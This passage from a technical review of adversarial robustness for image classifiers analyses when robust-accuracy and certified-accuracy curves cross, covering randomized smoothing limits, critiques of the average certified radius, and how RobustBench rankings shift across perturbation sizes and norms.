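If the gap between two curves changes slowly with perturbation size, a slight error in robust accuracy moves the crossing a long way. For example, of two networks trained by Ding and colleagues, the one trained at 16/255 leads the one trained at 20/255 by 3.0 points at 8/255 and trails it by 1.9 points at 16/255, so the gap changes by only about 0.6 points for each 1/255. With 10,000 images, the unpaired standard error of the gap is about 0.7 points. The crossing is near 12/255, but its 95% interval runs from roughly 10/255 to 14/255. If the attack missed one percentage point more of the images on one network than on the other, the measured crossing would move by a further 1.6/255.

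The error curves of the networks trained at 4/255 and 20/255 cross far more steeply. The gap between them changes by about 6 points for each 1/255 of perturbation size, so sampling error moves the estimated crossing by only about 0.2/255 either way. Drawing a straight line between the tested sizes of 4/255 and 8/255 adds more uncertainty, which testing at 6/255 and 7/255 would reduce.

An unpaired comparison on only 1,000 images would not establish the first of these reversals. The network trained at 16/255 would still clearly lead at 4/255, but the gaps at 8/255, 12/255, 16/255 and 20/255 could all be due to chance.

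### Training the same network again

The points above apply to comparing two particular networks. Showing that one training method overtakes another also requires accounting for variation between training runs, which differ in their random starting weights and the order of the images.

Robust accuracy often varies little between runs of the same training method. *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that five runs of ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10 averaged 52.6% robust accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.18 points. Five runs of the paper's own method averaged 54.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.13 points, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the difference. Five runs in *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) all fell between 22.1% and 22.5%.

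Other methods vary more between runs. In *Robustifying ℓ∞ Adversarial Training to the Union of Perturbation Models* (2021), two methods had standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.7 points over four runs each at ℓ∞ size 0.03. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.7 points over three runs. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between single runs of each has a standard deviation of 0.7, so differences of up to about 1.4 points could easily arise by chance. *Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (2023) handles small gains better, repeating the training and applying a t-test to the results.

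These figures describe variation at fixed perturbation sizes, so they do not directly show how far a crossing moves from run to run. For curves as close as those of the networks trained at 16/255 and 20/255, a change of 0.7 points in the gap would move the crossing by more than 1/255.

Certified robustness can vary widely between training runs that differ only in their random seed. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 28.8 percentage points over ten such runs, and a gap of 83 points between the best and the worst.

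## Certified classifiers smoothed with different amounts of noise

A weak attack cannot distort a curve drawn from certified radii, but such curves can still cross. Some of the clearest examples come from randomised smoothing.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier, called the base classifier, and build a smoothed classifier from it. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in the image and returns the label that the base classifier is most likely to give the result. To certify one image, they follow these steps:

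1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as a guess.
2. Classify n = 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the label's true probability. The bound may be wrong with probability at most α = 0.001.
4. If p is above 1/2, certify the ℓ2 radius σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the function Φ used earlier. Otherwise, abstain.

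If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the same label, p is about 0.989 and Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.29. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius is 0.57.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose an adversary moves the image by a distance s. Many base classifiers would give the label to a share p of the original noisy copies. The one that loses most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to it, and its share falls to

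Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − s/σ).

The majority label's probability stays above 1/2 as long as s is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), so the label cannot change within that distance. The argument assumes nothing about the base classifier, so it works for networks too large for other certification methods. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence that had worked on full-size ImageNet images.

### Why the noise level changes the ranking

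The radius that a given p can certify grows in proportion to the noise level σ, but more noise also hides more of the image, so the base classifier labels fewer noisy copies correctly. An image counts towards certified accuracy at radius r if the smoothed classifier labels it correctly and p is at least Φ(r/σ), a threshold that depends heavily on σ.

| Certified radius (ℓ2) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
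|---|---|---|---|---|
| p needed with σ = 0.25 | 84.1% | 97.7% | 99.87% | 99.997% |
| p needed with σ = 0.5 | 69.1% | 84.1% | 93.3% | 97.7% |
| p needed with σ = 1.0 | 59.9% | 69.1% | 77.3% | 84.1% |

At small radii, all three requirements are modest, and the classifier with the least noise usually does best because its images are the clearest. At radius 0.75, the classifier with σ = 0.25 can misclassify only about one in 800 noisy copies and still meet its requirement, while the one with σ = 1.0 can misclassify more than one in five.

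The top right requirement is impossible to meet with 100,000 copies. Even if every copy gets the same label, a label with true probability α^(1/n) would produce that result with probability α, so p can be no higher than α^(1/n). For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, this is 99.993%, which limits the radius to

σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)) ≈ 3.81σ.

The largest certifiable radius with these settings is therefore 0.46 for σ = 0.12, 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1.0. This cap is the same for every classifier, even one that gives every picture the same label and so cannot be made to change its answer.

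Increasing the number of copies to a million would raise the cap for σ = 0.25 only from 0.95 to 1.09, and a radius of 2 would take about 10¹⁶ copies. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for 100,000 copies, so at that speed 10¹⁶ copies of a single image would take around 50,000 years. Larger images are slow to certify even with the customary number of copies. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for 50,000 ImageNet images at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor.

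### Where the certified curves cross

For each noise level, Cohen and colleagues trained a separate CIFAR-10 network on images with that amount of noise added, then certified it on the full test set. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Radius (ℓ2) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.12 | **83%** | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.25 | 77% | **61%** | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
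| σ = 0.50 | 66% | 55% | **43%** | **32%** | **22%** | 14% | 8% |
| σ = 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | **22%** | **17%** | **14%** |

All six pairs of classifiers change order as the radius grows. The classifier with σ = 0.12 falls behind σ = 0.25 by radius 0.5, and possibly by 0.25, where it trails by one point in rounded figures. It falls behind σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00 between 0.25 and 0.5. The classifier with σ = 0.25 falls behind σ = 0.50 at about 0.5 and behind σ = 1.00 between 0.5 and 0.75. The curves for σ = 0.50 and σ = 1.00 meet at about 1.0. In every pair, each classifier leads by at least 6 points at some radius, so sampling error on 10,000 images cannot explain the reversals.

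The cap would be enough to cause all six crossings, since the classifier with less noise starts ahead and reaches its cap at a smaller radius. But the three crossings among the classifiers with σ = 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 happen well below either cap, so more noisy copies would not remove them.

On ImageNet, where Cohen and colleagues certified 500 images, the cap matters more.

| Radius (ℓ2) | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
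|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The classifier with σ = 0.50 is 3 points ahead of the one with σ = 1.00 at radius 1.5 and 19 points behind at 2.0. In between lies its cap of 1.91. With only 500 images the 3-point lead could be luck, but if it is real, the cap may be the whole reason for the reversal. (The paper's summary table names σ = 0.50 as the best noise level at radius 2.0. This must be a misprint, because no classifier with that much noise can certify a radius of 2.0 from 100,000 copies.)

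Whether a smoothed classifier outperforms another certified classifier can also depend on the radius. On CIFAR-10, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with a later version of KW, using the same small network for both. Smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii.

### A crossing of certificates may not be a crossing of classifiers

At radius 1.0, the CIFAR-10 classifier with σ = 0.25 has a certified accuracy of 0% and the one with σ = 0.50 has 22%. Both figures are lower bounds on robust accuracy. The certificates are consistent with the first classifier having a true robust accuracy at this radius of anything from 0% up to its clean accuracy of 77%.

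Proving a true reversal would also require an upper bound, as in the comparison of KW with adversarial training at 2/255. The classifier with σ = 0.25 is more accurate on unchanged images, so an attack of size 1.0 that lowers its accuracy below 22% would be enough.

A certificate can fall short of the true distance by any amount. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a base classifier on a line that predicts "minus" in an interval around zero and "plus" everywhere else. Let σ be 1 and let the interval run from −0.613 to 0.613. At zero, 54% of the noisy copies land outside the interval, so the smoothed classifier predicts plus with a certified radius of only 0.1. At any other point, even more copies land outside, so the smoothed classifier predicts plus everywhere and no perturbation can change its prediction. For a linear classifier with two classes, however, the certificate gives the exact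 distance, apart from sampling error.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that no formula can certify a larger radius from the label probabilities alone. Certifying a larger radius therefore requires more information about the network or better use of the noisy copies. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) try both in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. They derive a larger radius for networks whose outputs cannot change too quickly with the input, and they compute tighter bounds on the probabilities of the leading label and its rivals.

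The usual procedure ignores how the remaining votes divide. Suppose the leading label has a probability of 45% and its closest rival has 10%. The formula σΦ⁻¹(p) certifies nothing, because p is below 1/2. The general version of the formula,

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where q is the rival's probability, gives a radius of 0.58σ. Delattre and colleagues note that the difference matters most at high noise levels, where the votes are more scattered. Switching to the general version would therefore tend to help classifiers with large σ and move their crossings with the others to smaller radii, although the classifiers themselves would be exactly the same.

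The certificate applies to an ideal vote over all possible noise, but a deployed classifier can take only a small sample. With 100 noisy copies per image and σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier abstained on 12% of unchanged images. An adversary could cause more abstentions by perturbing an image within its certified radius until the vote is nearly tied.

### The average certified radius

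When certified curves cross, a table of accuracies by radius has no overall winner. From 2020, many papers on smoothing instead ranked their models by the average certified radius, which is the mean of the certified radii over the test set, counting misclassified images as zero. It equals the area under the certified-accuracy curve and is a lower bound on the mean minimum adversarial distance.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, measured it for CIFAR-10 classifiers at seven noise levels.

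| Noise level σ | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Average among correctly classified images | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Clean accuracy on the worst class | 67.8% | 55.4% | 42.4% | 20.8% | 9.8% | 5.4% | 1.2% |

The average does not distinguish σ = 0.50 from σ = 1.00, because the difference of 0.01 is smaller than the standard deviation of 0.03 at σ = 0.50. But at σ = 1.00 the classifier gets only about a fifth of the images in its worst class right, compared with two fifths at σ = 0.50. Averaging over only the correctly classified images is more misleading, because it ranks σ = 3.00 first even though that classifier almost never recognises images from one of the ten classes.

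Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the uneven accuracy to how voting over noisy copies changes the region of images that get each label. If a region is small or surrounded by other labels, strong noise moves most copies of its images outside it, and the region shrinks or disappears.

### The case against the average

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that researchers should stop using the average altogether. They begin with a classifier that gives every image the same label. If there are K equally common classes, it is right on a share 1/K of the images. Noise never changes its answer, so each of those images reaches the cap and the average certified radius is

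(σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n)).

This grows without limit as n increases. To exceed a target M, it is enough to choose n larger than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ). (The printed proof has this fraction upside down.)

Increasing n is an impractical way to exploit the flaw. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1.0 and the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores 0.38, below the 0.53 of an ordinary smoothed network. To beat the paper's best score at that noise level, 0.844, it would need about 4 × 10¹⁷ copies per image. Raising σ is much easier, because noise does not reduce the constant classifier's accuracy. At σ = 2.5 it scores 0.95 with 100,000 copies, which would beat every CIFAR-10 classifier that Sun and colleagues tested.

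The theorem is about the mean distance, and smoothed classifiers are just an easy way to see it. A constant classifier has 10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at every perturbation size, so the area under its accuracy curve becomes large if the range of sizes is wide enough. It can also beat real classifiers at particular radii. At radius 1.75, for example, the ordinary smoothed network with σ = 1.0 has a certified accuracy of only 9.2%.

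Sun and colleagues' second example shows how the order of two classifiers can depend on n. The example has two equally common classes, and σ is 1. One classifier always predicts the same class, and the other gives the correct label to 90% of the noisy copies of every image.

| Noisy copies per image (n) | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average certified radius, constant classifier | 0.565 | 0.750 | 0.913 |
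| Average certified radius, 90% classifier | 0.544 | 0.756 | 0.909 |

The lead changes twice, and the constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies. At 100,000 copies, it has about 1.91 against 1.27. Sun and colleagues find it absurd to count a classifier that is wrong on half of all images as the more robust one.

With 100,000 copies, the constant classifier has 50% certified accuracy up to radius 3.81, while the other has 100% up to about 1.27 and none beyond. The second is therefore much better for perturbations smaller than 1.27. The constant classifier still has the higher average because the cap is at such a large radius.

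The average also gives some improvements much more weight than others. With σ = 1, raising the share of correct copies for one image from 99% to 99.9% increases its certified radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Raising the share for another image from 0% to 76% adds about the same amount to the average, while raising it only to 49% adds nothing. The radius's slope as a function of this share is 2.5 at 50%, about 37 at 99% and more than 1,000 close to 100%.

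I think this objection is only partly fair. The easy image does gain a radius of 0.7, and someone who cares about distances may not mind how many noisy copies that took. Certified accuracy at a fixed radius also does not reflect an improvement from 0% to 49%. The stronger objection is that, in an average, large gains on easy images can offset the loss of difficult ones. Sun and colleagues give the example of a face recognition system that scores well but never learns certain faces.

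### What training for a larger average did to the curves

Sun and colleagues compared seven training methods on CIFAR-10 at three noise levels. Gaussian training, introduced by Cohen and colleagues, only adds noise to the training images. Consistency also penalises the network when its output varies between noisy copies, and CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard images. Sun and colleagues designed the seventh method to raise the average by concentrating on easy images. The table gives certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 for four of the seven.

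| Training method | Average certified radius | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | **68.7%** | **57.6%** | 45.7% | 34.0% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | **57.6%** | 50.3% | 42.9% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | **50.5%** | **44.6%** | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Easy images | **0.760** | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 44.4% | **38.9%** | **29.0%** |

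The average ranks these four methods in the reverse order of their clean accuracy. Using the same σ does not prevent reversals. Among all seven methods, 20 of the 21 pairs change order somewhere on the tabulated curves at this noise level, although some of the leads are well under a point. The exception is CAT-RS and SmoothMix.

The easy-image method makes three changes to Gaussian training. After a warm-up period, it discards the training images that the network rarely gets right under noise. It then samples the remaining images with large certified radii more often. Finally, it looks for noise of the usual length that makes the network fail, so that the network can still learn from even very easy images.

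At σ = 1.0, the method discarded 42% of the training images and still raised the average from the previous best of 0.815 to 0.844. Its leads at the other noise levels were tiny. At σ = 0.25 it scored 0.564 against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but its mean over three training runs was 0.561, so that lead may be due to chance. On ImageNet it did not beat the best earlier method at any noise level, though it achieved 85% to 97% of that method's gain over Gaussian training.

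Sun and colleagues take this as evidence that earlier progress came from favouring easy images. They also measured how strongly easy and hard images influence the network's weights during training. The average influence of an easy image was 0.45 times that of a hard one in Gaussian training and 4.28 times in CAT-RS.

With only the first two changes, discarding the hard images and sampling the easy ones more often, the network at σ = 0.5 had 68.5% clean accuracy, almost the same as with Gaussian training. Its certified accuracy was 2.5 to 8.7 points higher at every nonzero radius in the table. Most of the loss at small radii came from adding the search for harmful noise, which lowered clean accuracy to 59.3%. The version with the search has the higher average (0.760 against 0.672), but the version without it has higher certified accuracy at radii up to 0.5, so I would choose it for small perturbations.

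The average certified radius was influential. Sun and colleagues surveyed 13 papers on smoothing from leading conferences between 2020 and 2024. Ten adapted the base model and claimed the best results so far. Eight of the ten reported the average certified radius, and seven made their claim without having higher certified accuracy at every radius.

### Reporting the whole distribution

If n and α are fixed, Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the best certified accuracy at each radius over all noise levels. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, this gives 83%, 61%, 43%, 32%, 22%, 17% and 14% as the radius increases. This curve suits a researcher who has already chosen a radius and wants to know what a training method can achieve there. But no single classifier has this curve, so someone who has to deploy one still needs the separate curves. The 83% comes from the classifier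 with σ = 0.12, whose certified accuracy is zero from 0.46 onwards, and the 14% comes from the one with σ = 1.00, whose clean accuracy is 47%.

When n may vary, they propose reporting the distribution of p over the test images, measured with many copies. One model is then better than another only if, for every value of p from 50% to 100%, at least as many images reach that value with the first model as with the second. This is the dominance test for robustness curves, with p instead of perturbation size on the horizontal axis, and it rightly leaves many pairs unranked.

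A reader can use the distribution to work out certified accuracy for other settings without running the network again. For example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1.0, 100 copies and α = 0.01 requires a p of about 81%. The easy-image classifier reaches that on 31.6% of the test images, so that is its expected certified accuracy. With 100,000 copies, it rises to 36.5%.

Distributions of p are directly comparable only between classifiers with the same noise level. A p of 90% certifies a radius of 0.32 when σ is 0.25 and 1.28 when σ is 1.0, so the reader has to convert p back into radii before comparing classifiers with different σ.

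Another solution is to vary σ from image to image. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) trains a second network to estimate a suitable noise level for each input. Training it took 2.5 hours on one GPU for CIFAR-10 and 63 hours on eight for ImageNet. Sun and colleagues warn that earlier attempts to vary the noise often broke the certificate's proof, because an adversary who perturbs the image may also change its noise level.

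### Smoothing papers since the criticism

Direct replies to Sun and colleagues are hard to find, and the average certified radius is still in use. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) claims a record average of 2.886 at σ = 1.0, apparently on MNIST, but it also reports certified accuracy by radius, as does *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

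Even full curves from different papers may not be comparable, because the certificates differ. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) reports certified error at chosen radii but computes the radius with a different formula from the one Cohen and colleagues use. If the top label has a probability of 99% and the runner-up has 1%, its formula gives 1.80σ and theirs gives 2.33σ. *RRISE* replaces most of the sampling with a network that predicts the label probabilities, then calibrates the resulting radii so that they hold with high probability. Two such curves could cross simply because their certificates differ.

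*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses certified accuracy partly because a classifier that predicts the majority class gets credit only when that prediction is correct. This is a weak safeguard when most of the test traffic belongs to one class, because a classifier that always predicts that class has a certified accuracy equal to the class's share of the traffic.

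The same paper also shows how a reported radius can be smaller than the perturbations that matter. It certifies ℓ2 radii of 0.05 and 0.15, but the attacks of concern change each feature by up to 0.05, which can add up to an ℓ2 change of 0.19 to 0.26. The paper acknowledges the gap and reports the fraction of inputs whose certified radius is large enough to cover those attacks.

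## Thirty published defences re-ranked across perturbation sizes

Readers comparing defences from different papers will probably start with the RobustBench leaderboard. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets the reference perturbation size at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, and at 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), researchers most often report the CIFAR-10 ranking at 8/255.

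### Four attacks at one size

RobustBench tests each model with AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in order. Each attack tries only the images on which the earlier ones failed.

1. APGD with the cross-entropy loss.
2. APGD with a rescaled version of the score difference, so that multiplying all the output scores by a constant makes no difference.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack that aims at particular wrong labels.
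4. Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs and no gradients.

An image counts as safe only if all four attacks in AutoAttack fail. These attacks need no tuning, so two laboratories testing the same model should get almost the same figure.

The best argument for RobustBench is that its attacks are more reliable than those in many of the original papers. Ding and colleagues reported 47.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 for their MMA network with the largest cut-off, but RobustBench lists an MMA network with the same clean accuracy (84.4%) at 41.4%. For TRADES, the two figures are 52.9% and 53.1%. The original attack therefore seems to have missed vulnerabilities in about 6% of the images on the MMA network and hardly any on TRADES. The MMA network led TRADES by only 0.7 points at 16/255, so that reversal may well be an artefact of the weaker attack.

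Croce and colleagues also restrict which models may enter. A model must have gradients that are generally non-zero, always give the same output for the same input, and not solve an optimisation problem while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make attacks fail without making the model much more robust.

They give two reasons for their choice of perturbation sizes. The norm and size should match those used to train the models, and no perturbation within the limit should change an image's true label. The second reason supports an upper limit but not 8/255 in particular, since a perturbation of 4/255 would not change the label either.

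The model list that accompanies Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues' *RobustBench* software includes 76 CIFAR-10 networks for ℓ∞ perturbations, the newest from 2024. The best has 73.7% robust accuracy at 8/255, up from 66.6% for the top model shown in the original paper.

The 13 networks ranked 37th to 49th have robust accuracies within one point of one another at 8/255, but their clean accuracies range from 85.3% to 91.7%. A vision transformer in 43rd place is 6.4 points ahead of the network in 38th place on unchanged images and 0.5 points behind at 8/255. If the gap between them changes linearly with perturbation size, their curves cross at about 7.5/255, so a slightly smaller reference size would have reversed their order. Among the top ten networks, 16 of the 45 pairs change order between size zero and 8/255, although some of the differences in clean accuracy are tiny.

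### An earlier benchmark built on curves

Dong and colleagues plotted their curves for eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models under 15 attacks. Some attacks used the model's gradients, while others relied on its outputs alone or on perturbations made for a different model.

The main example of a reversal compares TRADES with PGD-AT, a network adversarially trained at 8/255. PGD-AT has the higher clean accuracy (87.3% against 84.9%). At 8/255, TRADES leads by 56.8% to 48.3% under an iterative gradient attack, and it is still ahead at 0.05 (about 13/255). At 0.15 (about 38/255), PGD-AT is ahead again.

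The second crossing probably matters little in practice. Ding and colleagues measured only 8.3% robust accuracy for TRADES at 20/255, and the crossing is at almost twice that size, where TRADES can have very little robust accuracy left.

Dong and colleagues' figures also imply a crossing at much smaller sizes. Their Convex model is a KW network trained at 2/255, while their RSE model adds random noise and averages several predictions. Under the same iterative attack, the median distance is 0.016 for Convex and 0.018 for RSE, so at size 0.017 RSE classifies more than half of the images correctly and Convex fewer than half. At 8/255, or 0.031, Convex leads by 34.3% to 23.5%, so the curves cross between about 4/255 and 8/255.

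RSE's rank depends even more on the attack than on the perturbation size. At 8/255 it comes fourth of the eight under the iterative attack. Under NES, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, it comes first with 79.7%, probably because the random noise makes the estimates inaccurate. RobustBench excludes randomised models partly for this reason.

Croce and colleagues object that Dong and colleagues' benchmark left out some of the strongest defences and attacks, and that in a few cases it reported higher robustness than the original papers did. These objections concern the benchmark's selection and attacks, not its use of robustness curves.

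*A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) also used curves, for 55 ImageNet models. Tang and colleagues (2021) had found transformers more robust than convolutional networks, while Mahmood and colleagues (2021) had found no advantage. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different perturbation sizes.

### Whole curves for a fixed number of queries

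Each additional perturbation size requires another run of AutoAttack, which is a practical reason to test at only one. Scionis and colleagues avoided these repeated runs by using minimum-norm attacks. They tested 20 CIFAR-10 models, labelled C1 to C20, and ten ImageNet models, labelled I1 to I10, on 1,000 images each. All the ImageNet models were trained for ℓ∞. Of the CIFAR-10 models, 12 were trained for ℓ∞, four for ℓ2, one for ℓ1, one for all three norms and two for ℓ0, which counts how many input values the adversary changes.

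The pool contains seven minimum-norm attacks, including an adaptation of APGD that changes the perturbation limit as it runs. When it finds a perturbation that causes a misclassification, it shrinks the limit to look for a smaller one. Otherwise, it expands the limit. Most of the attacks can start from several random points, and all can target specific wrong labels.

Running the whole pool would be very expensive, so Scionis and colleagues select from it as follows:

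1. Measure cost in queries, where each forward or backward pass through the model counts as one.
2. Start with no attacks.
3. Find the addition that brings the measured curves closest to those of the whole pool per extra query, and make it.
4. Repeat until the total reaches 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image.

Each larger selection extends the smaller one, so a researcher can stop at 4,000 queries and resume later.

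Scionis and colleagues score an attack by how close it comes to the whole pool of attacks. On a plot of robust accuracy against perturbation size, an attack that never succeeds leaves a flat line at clean accuracy. The score is the area an attack removes from under that line, as a percentage of the area the whole pool removes. The researchers chose attacks using 17 of the models and tested them on the other 13. With 12,000 queries, the chosen attacks had an average score of 99.6% in ℓ∞ on those 13, compared with 99.2% for AutoAttack.

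This comparison slightly favours their method. The scores measure closeness to their own pool, which does not include AutoAttack. AutoAttack's curve is also reconstructed by drawing straight lines between ten perturbation sizes. Where the true curve bends upwards, those lines lie above it and make AutoAttack look weaker.

A comparison at the reference sizes avoids both problems. In ℓ∞, AutoAttack finds an average of 0.2 percentage points more errors on the 13 models. In ℓ2, the new method finds 1.5 points more. The largest difference is for I3, whose robust accuracy at ℓ2 size 3.0 is 20.3% under AutoAttack and 15.5% under the new method.

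AutoAttack used an average of 6,558 queries per image to test C6 at 8/255 alone, and measured a robust accuracy of 66.5%. The new method drew the whole curve with 4,000 queries and gave 66.7% at 8/255. The number of queries needed is therefore no longer a good reason to test such a model at only one size.

AutoAttack still has an advantage against defences that hide their gradients, because it includes Square Attack, which works without gradients. The other pool has no such attack, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that these defences may look more robust than they are.

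### An index that ranks by mean distance

Scionis and colleagues also propose the Defense Optimality Index, which ranks models without a reference size. For each image, they take the largest distance that any model in the comparison achieves. These distances define a hypothetical best defence, whose robust-accuracy curve they call the defence frontier. A model's index is the area under its robust-accuracy curve divided by the area under the frontier, both measured up to the size at which the frontier reaches zero.

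No model has a larger distance than the frontier on any image, so every model's curve has also reached zero by that size. Each area is therefore the complete area under the curve, which equals the mean distance:

index of a model = its mean distance / mean of the largest distances.

The denominator is the same for every model, so the index ranks them by mean distance. In the five-image example from the start, A's distances were all 3 and B's were 1, 1, 5, 9 and 9. The largest distances for each image are 3, 3, 5, 9 and 9, with a mean of 5.8. A's index is 3/5.8, or 52%, and B's is 5/5.8, or 86%.

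Scionis and colleagues list as a limitation that the index depends on which models are included. This affects the models' scores but not their order relative to each other. For example, adding a very robust model would raise the denominator and lower every other model's index.

### How many pairs change order?

Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack at ten perturbation sizes to show that rankings at one size are unstable. Over that range, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models move by at least five ranks in ℓ2, and all ten ImageNet models move by at least two in ℓ∞.

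These counts make the changes in ranking look larger than they are. At very small sizes the ranking is close to a ranking by clean accuracy, and at very large sizes few correctly classified images remain to separate the models. A small change in robust accuracy can also move a model several ranks. Under AutoAttack, five CIFAR-10 models score between 64.2% and 65.8% at ℓ2 size 0.5, and I3, I9 and I10 score 53.9%, 53.8% and 53.0% at ℓ∞ size 4/255. Changes of less than one point could reorder those last three.

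A stricter test compares each pair's order at the reference size with its order by mean distance. If one model has higher robust accuracy at the reference size and the other has the larger mean distance, their measured curves must cross. The table applies this test to the published results for 12,000 queries. The last column counts the pairs whose robust accuracies at the reference size differ by less than 2 points, which is roughly one standard error for unpaired samples of 1,000 images.

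| Data set and norm | Reference size | Pairs | Pairs in opposite order | Of these, less than 2 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ1 | 12 | 190 | 2 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.5 | 190 | 28 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 8/255 | 190 | 4 | 3 |
| ImageNet, ℓ1 | 40 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 3.0 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 4/255 | 45 | 4 | 3 |

Of the 705 pairs, 42 (6%) change order, and 19 of those are close at the reference size. The number of crossings is higher, because two curves can cross even if the same model leads on both measures. But for most pairs, replacing the reference size with the mean distance would not change which model ranks higher.

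Two models account for 19 of the 28 changes in ℓ2 on CIFAR-10. C8, trained for ℓ1, rises from 14th at size 0.5 to third by mean distance. C9, trained for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together, rises from 15th to seventh. Their curves fall much more slowly than those of most models trained for ℓ∞. For example, C19 leads C9 by 70.3% to 58.9% at size 0.5, but C9 overtakes it at a larger size and has a slightly higher index (60.4% against 59.5%).

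The four models trained for ℓ2 hardly change order. C11 comes first on both measures and C5 last. C2 and C13 swap places, but they are only 0.1 points apart at size 0.5. RobustBench's ℓ2 leaderboard is for models trained in that norm, so most of the instability in the ℓ2 ranking comes from models that would not appear on it. That instability still matters to anyone who needs ℓ2 protection and is willing to use a model trained for another norm.

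Changing the norm usually affects the ranking far more than changing the perturbation size. C6 ranks third at 8/255 in ℓ∞ and first by mean distance in that norm, but only 16th by mean distance in ℓ2. C8 rises from 16th in ℓ∞ to third in ℓ2. C10 and C11 have the same architecture and come from the same paper, but C10 was trained for ℓ∞ and C11 for ℓ2. C11 ranks first in ℓ2 and 12th in ℓ∞, while C10 ranks 13th in ℓ2 and ninth in ℓ∞.

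### Crossings beyond the reference size in ℓ∞

The four ranking changes in ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 affect the three models with the highest robust accuracy, among others. The table lists five of the affected models. Their clean accuracies come from the RobustBench list, where each model can be identified by its training paper and robust accuracy.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Index in ℓ∞ |
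|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 92.2% | 67.9% | 83.8% |
| C19 | 92.4% | 67.8% | 83.7% |
| C6 | 88.7% | 66.7% | 87.7% |
| C20 | 93.7% | 64.7% | 79.5% |
| C17 | 89.0% | 62.6% | 81.7% |

C6 has higher error than C4 on unchanged images and at 8/255, but its mean distance is larger, so it must have lower error at some other size. That size is much more likely to be above 8/255 than below it, where the curves would have to cross twice.

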